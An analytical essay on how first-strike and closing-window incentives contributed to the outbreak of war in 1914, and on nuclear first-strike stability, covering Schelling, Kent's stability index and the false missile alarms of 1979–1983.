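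Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed after German preparations began. His Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, feared that the Russians would attack his troops while they were still getting off their trains in Galicia. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was less anxious, and at one point thought that Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

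For Van Evera, the incentive to mobilise first depends on how long a government can keep its preparations secret, how far the head start would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, going first brings no advantage.

Secrecy was the most doubtful of the three. Russian officers remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia in 1912 without their noticing, and they were determined not to let it happen again. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently also believed that Russia could mobilise without Germany finding out at once. But rumours of the 30 July mobilisation order reached Berlin the same night, and reliable confirmation came at 11.45 the next morning, so the secret lasted less than eighteen hours. The German ambassador stunned the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the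 red posters that called up the reservists.

The preliminary measures of 25 and 26 July stayed hidden longer, for up to two days. Allowing for the time governments needed to respond, Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by moving before an enemy that was about to move. Most of the generals who worried about delay thought one to three days would matter, so their hurry made sense given what they believed an attack could achieve.

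The timetables also left leaders without moderate options. When the Russian government announced that it would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, its generals replied that they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and make later mobilisation against Germany impossible. On 1 August, when a misunderstanding in London briefly raised hopes of British neutrality, Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told him it could not be done. Both sets of generals probably exaggerated the difficulty, but neither the tsar nor the emperor had another plan.

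Germany was the only country where mobilisation itself meant war. The German plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to defeat France in a few weeks by attacking through Belgium, before the slower Russian army was ready. The railways through Belgium met at Liège, and the Germans could capture its bridges and tunnels intact only if they arrived before the Belgians had prepared their defences. Troops therefore had to set out as soon as mobilisation began. A small party entered Luxembourg on the evening of 1 August, and the main force followed the next day.

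Van Evera counts the attack on Liège as preemptive because it forestalled Belgian preparations. Germany did have a large first-strike advantage there, but the attack was not preemptive in the usual sense because Belgium was not about to attack anyone. It still mattered for the wider crisis because it meant that Germany could not mobilise and then wait to see what Russia would do.

### The belief that attack was easy

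Generals could think a day's delay disastrous only if they believed a small advantage would let an attacker break through. Van Evera calls the exaggerated form of this belief the cult of the offensive. Machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but European officers mostly explained this evidence away.

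Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, offered a proof that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and he left out that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers must cross open ground. Other officers believed that attacking raises morale enough to offset the enemy's firepower.

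Van Evera argues that this belief made several dangers worse, though his evidence is better for some than for others. The first is expansion. If conquest is easy, a country needs more territory to be safe and can expect to gain it easily. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. But German leaders did not always believe their own warnings. In 1910 Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, soon to be foreign secretary, admitted that nobody would start a war if Germany did not. Van Evera replies that the public did believe the warnings and that its pressure then limited what the government could do. This may be true, but it implies that German leaders used fear as a tool of policy as much as they were driven by it.

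To assess the incentive to move first, Van Evera examines Russia's three steps towards mobilisation, France's early measures and the attack on Liège. The governments tried to hide all of these except Russia's partial mobilisation, which suggests that they thought a head start was worth having. But Russia told Austria-Hungary in advance what would make it mobilise, and Germany gave Russia a similar warning. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

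Even that may be an overstatement. William Mulligan, in his survey of the historical debate for 1914-1918-online, notes that in the last days of peace governments valued the appearance of self-defence more than the military benefits of a sudden strike. The French kept their troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor, and they delayed full mobilisation until they had firm news of German moves. Joffre may have fully believed that each day's delay would lose ten to twelve miles of territory, but his government valued British support more.

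The evidence on rigid planning is stronger. If attack is easy and France is bound to join Russia, it makes sense to defeat France first, and leaving one frontier unguarded is reckless. Van Evera calls the Schlieffen Plan a sensible response to conditions that did not exist. Under the actual conditions, Germany would have done better with the plan of Moltke's uncle, chief of staff until 1888, which called for defence in the west and a limited attack on Russia.

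Secrecy perhaps did the most damage, though it gets less attention than the race to mobilise. The army guarded the Liège plan so closely that Bethmann Hollweg did not know of it. German diplomats never clearly told the other powers that German mobilisation would mean an immediate attack. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, therefore thought there would still be time for diplomacy after the armies had mobilised, and did not press Russia to hold back. Whether or not anybody feared a surprise attack, the desire to launch one helped cause the war by keeping information from people who wanted to prevent it.

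Van Evera thinks that if European leaders had understood the power of defence, the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed small and soon been forgotten. This seems too confident. Understanding how much machine guns favoured defenders would have given Germany less reason to fear Russia and Russia less reason to hurry, but the ministers in Vienna wanted a war with a much smaller country and would still have expected to win it.

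### Germany's closing window

German leaders also feared that their window for winning a war was closing, whether or not Russia attacked in 1914. A window is a temporary period of relative strength or weakness that gives a state a reason to act before it is too late. Russia's Great Programme of 1913–14 was to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent and its officer corps by 29 percent over four years, and new railways in Poland would bring that army to the German frontier faster. Many people in Berlin thought that by 1916 or 1917 Germany would no longer be able to win.

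Moltke said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. According to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke urged him in May 1914 to pursue a policy that would provoke a war soon, while Germany still had a chance. Jagow wrote this down after the war, when he had reason to blame the army, but he had made a similar argument himself in a telegram of 18 July 1914. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a fight if one came. Bethmann Hollweg later conceded that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

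Germany had helped to create the window. Its army increases after 1912 provoked larger ones in Russia and France, and those alarmed the Germans in 1914. The murder in Sarajevo then made the moment look especially good for war. A war over the Balkans would bring in Austria-Hungary from the beginning, which a war over a colony might not, and would give Germany a respectable cause that might keep Britain out.

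The Austrians reasoned in the same way about Serbia, which had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Some in France also thought the time was right. The French general staff had concluded in 1912 that a war arising in the Balkans would tie down Austrian troops in Serbia and give the Entente its best chance of victory. On 29 July the French president, Raymond Poincaré, reportedly said it would be a pity to avoid war because conditions would never be better. A government that thinks the present moment favourable has less reason to fear it, so these views count against explaining 1914 by fear alone.

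Van Evera later tested window theory in *Causes of War* (1999) on Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. Japan is the clearest case. In late 1941 its navy was about 70 percent as large as the American one, and Japanese planners expected the figure to drop to about 30 percent by 1944, when the ships Congress had ordered in 1940 would be in service. The American oil embargo of 1941 made the problem more urgent, because the Japanese fleet had fuel for two years at most, and Japan attacked that December.

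Hitler also spoke of a deadline, telling his commanders in November 1937 that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest because its lead in rearmament would then be gone. But he wanted conquest in any case, so the closing window explains the timing of his attack better than the motive. A window can also close without a war, as it did for the United States. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, planners in Washington named 1954 as the year when a Soviet attack could do disastrous harm. Some officers wanted to strike before then, but neither President Truman nor President Eisenhower did so.

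The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked in 1984 whether states act on windows of opportunity at all, since history contains many more windows than wars. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, yet Germany did not attack. One answer is that Germany had an opportunity in 1905 but faced no threat, because it did not yet expect to be at Russia's mercy within three years. Another answer comes from Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor until 1909, who said the Moroccan crisis of 1911 had been a bad occasion for war because Britain would have been the first opponent and Austria-Hungary would have had no duty to help. Both answers are reasonable, but each adds a condition that a window must meet, which makes the theory harder to refute.

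In *Causes of War*, Van Evera says that windows, or false perceptions of them, arguably contributed to nine major wars since 1756. By his count, first-move advantages arguably contributed to about seven since 1740, including the First World War. He also says that a first-move advantage rarely produces a true reciprocal fear of surprise attack. More often it leads one side to strike early, or makes governments hide their strength and grievances, so the other side does not see how close war is.

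### How a window adds to the fear of attack

A closing window and a first-strike advantage are more dangerous together than either is alone. A small change to Schelling's simple game shows why. In that game peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and a player waits as long as the chance, p, that the other side will attack without cause is below 1 − h. Suppose now that one side expects to be weaker in a few years, so that peace today is worth only v to it. If the other side has decided to wait, then waiting is worth (1 − p)v − ph to the declining side and attacking is worth (1 − p)h. Waiting is better when

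p < 1 − h/v.

The table gives the largest chance of an unprovoked attack that the declining side can tolerate before it prefers to strike.

| Value of peace, v | Small first-strike advantage (h = 0.2) | Large first-strike advantage (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% |

A side in steep decline can still be patient if surprise gains little, but it loses all patience if surprise gains a lot. At the bottom right, even the slightest chance of an unprovoked attack is enough to make the declining side strike. Van Evera makes the same argument about 1914. Russian growth frightened the Germans so badly, he argues, because they thought that whoever had the larger army could simply march in.

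The danger then spreads to the side that is getting stronger, which has every reason to want peace. If Russia has a 30 percent chance of attacking without cause and h is 0.5, Germany waits when v is 1 and strikes when v is 0.6. Russia can work this out too, so it now has to expect an attack even though its own intentions have not changed.

Russian generals seem to have reasoned much like this. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, said afterwards that the Germans were known to want a war before the Russian arms programme was complete. Mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would have left the German front open and might therefore have brought disaster. Russia mobilised everywhere to forestall a German preventive attack.

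That mobilisation closed a second, much shorter window for Germany. A British ambassador remarked that Germany "has the speed and Russia has the numbers". Germany's advantage would be greatest in the first weeks of a war and would shrink as Russian troops arrived by train. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany was losing that advantage daily, so German leaders who had worried about the military balance in 1917 began to worry about how it would change in the following week.

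### Allies, generals and war aims

Several critics accept most of these facts but dispute their causes. Scott Sagan agreed in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that every major power planned a rapid offensive that left little time for diplomacy, but he did not think a cult of the offensive was needed to explain this. Countries with exposed allies need to be able to attack. If Germany sent most of its army against France, Russia could help only by invading Germany from the east. A Russian army that could only defend Russian soil could not have protected France or Serbia.

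Van Evera can reply that allies matter so much only when conquest is easy, since a France that could hold its own frontier would not have needed Russia to invade Germany. But he concedes that a purely defensive Russia would have had to leave Austria-Hungary free to attack Serbia. Sagan's point therefore holds for any country that wants to protect a weak friend it cannot reach. It is less convincing for Germany, because the elder Moltke's plan would have helped Austria-Hungary without an invasion of Belgium.

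The historian Marc Trachtenberg disputed the idea that leaders lost control of events. He argued that statesmen understood well enough what mobilisation would lead to, and that Russia's leaders ordered it because they had come to think war unavoidable. The tsar's conduct supports the view that leaders were still in control. On the evening of 29 July he cancelled a general mobilisation by telephone after receiving a telegram from Wilhelm II, and he restored it the next day only after Sazonov had argued with him at length.

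On the other side, Van Evera cites the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, who found that Sazonov had the distinct impression that German mobilisation did not amount to war. The two accounts can be reconciled, because civilian leaders made the decisions, but their generals had left them few options and had not told them everything about those options. A better-informed Sazonov might have mobilised anyway if he thought war was coming, so his lack of information does not show that the war was an accident.

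Keir Lieber made a more damaging criticism in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He used newly available evidence to argue that German leaders went to war to dominate the continent and expected a long and bloody war. If so, the many boasts Van Evera quotes, such as the emperor's promise to his troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, did not reflect what the planners believed. Jack Snyder, whose work on the offensive doctrines of 1914 had appeared alongside Van Evera's, replied to Lieber the following year and defended the view that insecurity had driven German policy.

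Lieber's evidence weakens the theory that Germany gambled on an easy victory more than it weakens window theory. Moltke argued to Jagow that Germany was still a match for its enemies but soon would not be, and someone who expects a terrible war whenever it comes can still prefer to fight it sooner. The evidence also makes it harder to call the war a mistake, because leaders who foresaw a long war and accepted that risk must have placed a very low value on peace or a high value on what they hoped to win.

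The oldest dispute among historians is over how much German leaders hoped to win. In the 1960s the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that they had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, when the emperor met his military chiefs, and that they wanted to escape troubles at home as well as abroad. They did feel encircled, but Fischer blamed this on their own threats over Morocco and the Balkans. Conservative historians, above all Gerhard Ritter, replied that the documents could be read in other ways. An angry note by the emperor in the margin of a dispatch, for example, might be evidence of a plan or only of his temper.

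Most historians had accepted Fischer's view by the 1970s, according to Mulligan, but the agreement has since weakened. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) write in *July 1914 revisited and revised* that the idea of full German responsibility is eroding. Christopher Clark and Thomas Otte, who wrote the two largest recent studies of the crisis, both spread the blame, though Clark is harder on Russia, France and Britain, and Otte on Vienna and Berlin. Mombauer holds all the governments partly responsible, but not equally, because leaders in Vienna and Berlin set out to create a crisis to which the others had to respond.

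Van Evera says his argument holds whether or not Fischer was right that Germany was aggressive. If Germany was aggressive, the cult of the offensive fed its ambitions and helped it hide them. If it was not, the cult explains why everyone mobilised so fast. The two cases call for different remedies, however. Stronger defences might have helped in both, but more time and better reassurance would have helped only if the German government wanted to be reassured.

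### European wars since 1648

If believing that attack is easy makes war more likely, wars should be more common when attack has the advantage. Fearon (1997) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that scholars had drawn this theory from the events of 1914 and then tested it on the same events. He compared two longer periods, one before and one after the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars.

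Fearon judged whether attack or defence was stronger in each period by looking at its wars, so that he did not have to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Long wars with many sieges and small gains are a sign that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles are a sign that attack was. Before 1789, campaigns were slow and centred on fortresses. After Napoleon, railways and mass armies made it possible to settle a war in weeks.

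| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average battle deaths of the great powers in such a war | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Attack was stronger in the nineteenth century, but great powers fought each other less than a third as often, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

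Fearon suggests that strong attack also makes war more frightening to the people who decide on it. A king who loses a war may give up only a frontier town when defence is strong, but he may see the enemy in his capital when attack is strong. Suppose a ruler values a share x of the region's territory at √x, so he minds losing territory more than he enjoys gaining the same amount. A war that brings all or nothing with equal chances is worth 0.5 to him, the same as holding a quarter of the region in peace. If a stalemate that leaves him with half is an equally likely third outcome, war is worth about 0.57, the same as holding nearly a third of the region in peace. Decisive war therefore leaves two such rulers more room for a bargain, since both would accept any peaceful division between 25 and 75 percent, compared with only 32 to 68 percent when stalemate is possible.

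Some evidence supports this. No great-power monarch between 1648 and the French Revolution lost his throne because of a lost war, but defeat brought down many governments afterwards. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975, which found that 44 percent of regimes that started and lost a war fell by violence during the war or within three years. Rulers also seem to have become more selective about the wars they started. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and almost three-quarters in the nineteenth century.

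That last figure also points to a weakness in Fearon's method. If cautious rulers fight only when they expect to win quickly, their wars will be short even if attack is no easier than before. The sample is small too, with only four great-power wars from 1815 to 1913. Other changes, such as the diplomatic settlement of 1815, may have kept the peace.

Some of his results do fit the theory. Distance helps the defender, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water. Great powers have also not fought each other directly on a large scale since acquiring nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. Van Evera had found in an earlier study that war and peace since 1815 closely followed the offence-defence balance. But he counted a country's willingness to help victims of aggression as part of the balance, and Fearon objected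 that this comes close to saying that peaceful diplomacy causes peace.

Faith in attack was strongest from about 1890, yet the great powers of Europe did not fight each other for another 24 years. Fearon's explanation of this delay is the most useful part of his paper for understanding 1914. He thinks that faith in attack made leaders reluctant to risk a war that might destroy them, but gave them a reason to hurry once a crisis had convinced them that war was coming.

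### Fear, calculation and ambition

One way to weigh the motives behind each decision is to ask whether the people who made it would have kept the peace if they had been certain that nobody was about to attack them. The leaders in Vienna would still have gone to war. No Serbian army was about to invade, and most of the ministers regarded a purely diplomatic success as worthless. They acted from a mixture of preventive calculation and ambition, wanting to stop a hostile neighbour from growing and to restore their empire's standing.

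The German promise of 5 July also fails the test, because nobody in Berlin expected a Russian attack that month. Van Evera believes that German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia alone to the existing peace, but preferred that peace to a world war that included Britain. If he is right, reassurance from St Petersburg could not have changed their minds in early July, although a clear threat from London might have. Their ambition is hard to separate from their fear of decline, because many Germans thought that a country that did not expand would not survive.

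Russia's general mobilisation passes the test for preemption, or at least comes closest. Sazonov and the generals did not want a war with Germany in 1914, three years before their army would be ready, and they acted because they expected one. French preparations look similar, apart from the remarks about a favourable moment. The German decision of 1 August is a mixed case. Bethmann Hollweg had by then tried to pull back from war, but once Russia mobilised, his generals told him that every day counted, which was true under their own plan. Moltke, however, had wanted this war for at least eighteen months, and the Russian mobilisation gave him his chance.

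Preventive calculation therefore did the most to bring about the crisis, and ambition in Vienna and Berlin mattered almost as much. In the last week, preemptive fear made a general war more likely and left fewer days for Bethmann Hollweg's second thoughts, or a plain British warning, to have any effect. It is doubtful that those extra days would have been enough, since Austria-Hungary was already shelling Belgrade and had refused to stop for talks.

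The political scientist Dan Reiter nevertheless counts 1914 among the few preemptive wars, which is understandable given that Russia mobilised before Germany. But that order was partly what German leaders had hoped for. Moltke had said in 1913 that the Slavs must begin the war, and Bethmann Hollweg wanted Germany to seem forced into it. After Russia mobilised, even the German socialists rallied to what looked like a war of defence. Admiral Georg von Müller, head of the emperor's naval cabinet, noted with satisfaction that the government had done very well in making Germany look like the victim.

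## The nuclear missile standoff: making a first strike pointless

The generals of 1914 feared losing ground if they mobilised a few days late, while American strategists of the late 1950s feared that a delay of a few hours could leave the United States unable to retaliate. The country relied mainly on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack could destroy those bombers on their airfields. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilised a very large share of the B-36s, which were then the main deterrent.

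Exposed American bombers gave both governments a reason to attack early. Soviet leaders could hope to escape retaliation by hitting the airfields first. An American president who thought an attack was coming would have to send the bombers or risk losing them, and Soviet leaders who foresaw this might attack even earlier.

Many of the people who worried about a surprise attack had Pearl Harbor in mind. Gavin objects in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that they misread it, because American demands on Japan had made war likely for months and only the place of the attack was a real surprise. But the strategists' argument also applies, and is much stronger, in a crisis that has already begun.

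Schelling's remedy was to protect weapons before people. He estimated in *The Strategy of Conflict* that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving.

### Hiding the weapons

To protect its nuclear weapons from a first strike, a government can keep some bombers in the air, put missiles in underground concrete shelters, or send them to sea in submarines. Aircraft run out of fuel and crews get tired. Concrete shelters protect missiles only as long as the enemy's missiles are inaccurate. A miss of two or three miles hardly matters when the target is a large city, but it can leave a buried missile unharmed.

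Submarines looked like the best place to put missiles, because an enemy would have to find them before it could attack them. Schelling thought the US Navy should look hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that there were none. He did not want the United States to be the only country with safe submarines, because Soviet leaders would have one less reason to fire their missiles early if those missiles were safe too.

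Hiding weapons makes them harder to inspect, which was a problem for the United States because it also wanted inspection. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "open skies", under which each side would let the other photograph its forces from the air. Inspectors can see that no attack is coming, but they can also see where the weapons are and when a storm or an epidemic has put them out of action.

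### Why more missiles can be safer

Schelling also argued that two large, equal missile forces can be safer than two small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack in order to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Firing one missile at each target leaves half of them, firing two leaves a quarter, and firing three leaves an eighth.

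| Missiles on each side | Survivors if the enemy fires an equal number | Missiles the enemy needs to leave only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 200 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 2,400 |

At 200 missiles each, neither side has any margin. An enemy who had hidden 40 extra missiles from the inspectors could fire a second shot at 40 of the targets and cut the survivors from 100 to 90. At 800 each, the same 40 missiles would cut the survivors only from 400 to 390. To leave only 100, the enemy would need three times as many missiles as its victim, and a force that large would be hard to build in secret.

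Schelling warned that this was too simple to justify an arms race. It assumes that each missile can destroy at most one other. During the 1970s both superpowers put several warheads on each missile, and 800 missiles with three warheads each carry the 2,400 warheads the table requires. The 100 surviving missiles would carry 300 warheads, so the victim could still retaliate, but equal numbers of missiles no longer gave the same protection.

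### Cities as hostages

Schelling concluded that weapons fit only for killing civilians are defensive. They cannot stop the enemy from retaliating, so their owner gains nothing by using them first, and if they are well hidden it loses nothing by waiting. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles loses most of its value once those missiles have been launched. Its owner therefore has a reason to fire early, which gives the enemy a reason to fire even earlier.

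Under this arrangement each country holds the other's population hostage without moving anybody. Schelling quoted Bernard Brodie's remark that deterrence might even call for "super-dirty bombs", because the enemy should fear even the few bombs that survive its first strike.

A missile defence that protects missile bases makes a first strike against them less useful. But one that protects cities may make a first strike more useful to the side that has it, since it would work best against the few missiles the enemy had left after being hit. This reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences.

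The main objection to making both sides' missiles safe from attack was that the United States wanted to protect its allies as well as itself. It had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, against much larger conventional forces. A threat to start a nuclear war over the city was hard to believe if the Soviet Union was certain to have missiles left to retaliate with. Schelling replied that safe missiles would make the threat of small nuclear reprisals more credible, because neither side would mistake them for the start of an all-out attack.

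In July 1961 President Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling applied this idea to Berlin. It advised that nuclear weapons, if used at all, should be used mainly to show the Soviet leaders how great the risk had become, and only secondarily to destroy militarily valuable targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this a "mug's game". He feared that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first side twelve, until somebody launched a full first strike to gain its advantages. Nitze's objection is strongest when a first strike still has advantages, so it also supports Schelling's case for protecting the weapons. But Gavin is right that advice to frighten the enemy with the risk of war is hard to reconcile with advice to reduce that risk.

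### Measuring the temptation

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, tried to measure how much incentive two sides' nuclear forces give them to strike first. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Kent recalls being troubled that standard calculations compared war only with peace. He and David Thaler based an index on Schelling's comparison between striking first and striking second, and published it in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* in 1989.

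Kent and Thaler first defined what a nuclear war costs each side:

C = D(self) + λ(1 − D(enemy))

D is the fraction of what a country values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage a country fails to do to its enemy. Kent set λ at 0.3 because a government would care more about limiting its own losses than about damaging its enemy. If both countries lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

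Let C₁ be the cost to a side if it strikes first and C₂ its cost if it strikes second. The index multiplies the two countries' ratios:

Index = (C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

An index of 1 means neither side gains by going first. The index falls to 0 if either side could start a war without loss.

As an invented example, suppose that whoever strikes first destroys 80 percent of what the other side values. If the victim's forces are exposed, its reply destroys 40 percent of what the attacker values. If they are well hidden, the reply destroys 75 percent.

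| | US ratio | Soviet ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces exposed | 0.46/0.98 = 0.47 | 0.46/0.98 = 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Only Soviet forces exposed | 0.46/0.875 = 0.53 | 0.81/0.98 = 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Both forces hidden | 0.81/0.875 = 0.93 | 0.81/0.875 = 0.93 | 0.86 |

When only Soviet forces are exposed, a Soviet first strike works no better than when both forces are hidden, and the Soviet loss from striking first is still 0.81. But waiting is more dangerous, so the Soviet ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.83. An American ability to destroy Soviet missiles therefore gives Soviet leaders a reason to attack.

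The ratios also show how likely an enemy attack must seem before a government would strike first. If peace brings no losses, the expected loss from waiting is C₂ multiplied by the chance that the enemy will attack. A government that considers only these losses should strike when that chance exceeds C₁/C₂. This threshold is 93 percent if both forces are hidden, but only 47 percent if both are exposed.

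Canavan (1997), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, used a similar ratio in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* to study missiles with several warheads. Each side had 1,000 missiles, and each warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying the missile it was aimed at. With three warheads per missile, the attacker's best choice was to aim about 70 percent of its warheads at the enemy's missiles. That left it 900 warheads for other targets, while the victim had only about 440 left to reply with. Striking first cost about 60 percent as much as striking second. With one warhead per missile, the costs were about equal.

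This is the argument for taking warheads off missiles. The US government gave it in 2010 as a reason for reducing its land-based missiles to one warhead each, as James Acton notes in a 2013 essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

Canavan's figures do not entirely support Schelling's argument for large forces. With only 100 missiles a side, the ratio for three-warhead missiles came within about 10 percent of the ratio for single warheads. Neither side could then hit more than a small part of the 1,000 other targets, so most of the cost to each side was damage it had failed to do, whoever struck first. Small forces do badly on Schelling's test, which was whether 100 missiles would survive. Whether large forces are more stable depends on whether a leader fears a fixed amount of retaliation or weighs everything the two forces could do.

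### Alerts and arms cuts

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) used Kent's index in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* and found that neither superpower had much to gain by striking first, which surprised people on both sides of the nuclear debate. Wohlstetter had called the balance delicate thirty years earlier. Both judgements may have been right, because missile submarines had gone into service in between.

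The analysts also found that cutting weapons could reduce stability. A treaty that halved the number of submarines without keeping a larger share at sea would remove some of the safest weapons. Some kinds of cheating on a treaty could improve stability, since an enemy cannot target missiles it cannot find. Kent admits that his team chose not to emphasise this finding. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would also generally weaken stability.

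Kent thought that putting forces on alert early in a crisis would make war less likely, contrary to what most people assume, because submarines that have left port and bombers ready to take off are harder to destroy. But Schelling had already seen that crews cannot stay on full alert for long, and that an enemy might wait until they have to stand down. A government that expects this may attack while its forces are still ready. Schelling proposed using the few days of full alert to negotiate a way for both sides to stand down. Forces that are safe even when they are not on alert avoid the problem, and Kent preferred them too.

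The index leaves out stress, bad information and mistakes about what the enemy intends, which Kent did not think anyone could quantify. It is therefore useful for comparing two sets of forces, but not for estimating how likely a war is.

### When an advantage does not lead to war

A first-strike advantage may be dangerous only when combined with other factors. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell studied games in which going first brings an advantage and yet nobody attacks. He found four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody attacks, and concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the advantage itself.

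One reason to doubt the usual argument is that it gives a frightened leader only two choices, to strike or to wait, when the leader may also be able to make a concession. For the exposed forces in the table, the loss is 0.46 from striking first and 0.98 from striking second. If the chance of an enemy attack is 60 percent, waiting brings an average loss of 0.59, so striking looks better. But if a concession brings a loss of 0.10 and cuts the chance of attack to 10 percent, the average total loss from conceding is only about 0.20, and the leader has no reason to strike.

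Powell's guarantee assumes that there are only two nuclear superpowers. Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, dropped this assumption and found a stricter condition. With M superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if a first strike would make sense only to a government that thought war more than (M − 1)/M likely. This threshold is 67 percent with three powers and 75 percent with four. Judging roughly by the ratios in the table, hidden forces pass this test easily and exposed forces fail it. Failing means only that the model no longer rules out war, not that war will follow.

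A leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in flight gains little by backing down, so false alarms are a harder test of nuclear forces than political crises are.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The information came from software used to simulate attacks in tests, and it had somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

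*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an alarm that officers doubted from the start because tension with the Soviet Union was low. Radar sites reported no missiles. After six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either, and the alarm ended.

On 3 June 1980 the computers failed in another way. NORAD regularly sent messages reporting 000 missiles launched, and a faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Again the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. The error returned three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that officers contained it at a lower level, though some bomber crews again started their engines.

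It is less certain how close these alarms came to reaching the president. In a well-known story, a military aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979 in 2012, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. Odom's notes, published in 2020, have raised doubts about whether it happened as Brzezinski remembered. Brzezinski may have combined two alarms.

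The documents support a calmer account of what the armed forces did. Most of their actions protected weapons and commanders from an attack, which is how Schelling thought a force should react to a doubtful warning, and none of them was irreversible. But if Brzezinski's story is even partly true, he had decided that the United States must hit back before anything had landed. He was thinking about the few minutes Carter would have to decide, although American submarines could have retaliated much later. Weapons that can survive an attack give a government more time only if it plans to use that time. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, argued that plans from the late 1970s to launch missiles during an attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

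Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alarms, but said that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because a false alarm could come during a crisis, when officers would be more nervous, or coincide with a Soviet missile test. In March 1980 a Soviet test launch had briefly appeared to threaten an area that included Alaska and the tip of Oregon, and officers needed about five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

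Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, and officials in Washington drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". One American official feared that the reply was needlessly insulting. The reply also did not address how either side could prove that an alert was a mistake. Schelling had suggested in 1960 that inspectors sent to monitor a nuclear test ban should have spare staff and equipment, so that in a crisis they could quickly confirm what each side's forces were doing.

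### The Soviet alarm and the war scare of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not act on the warning. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting a panicked retaliation. The alarm and his doubts are well established, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had believed the warning.

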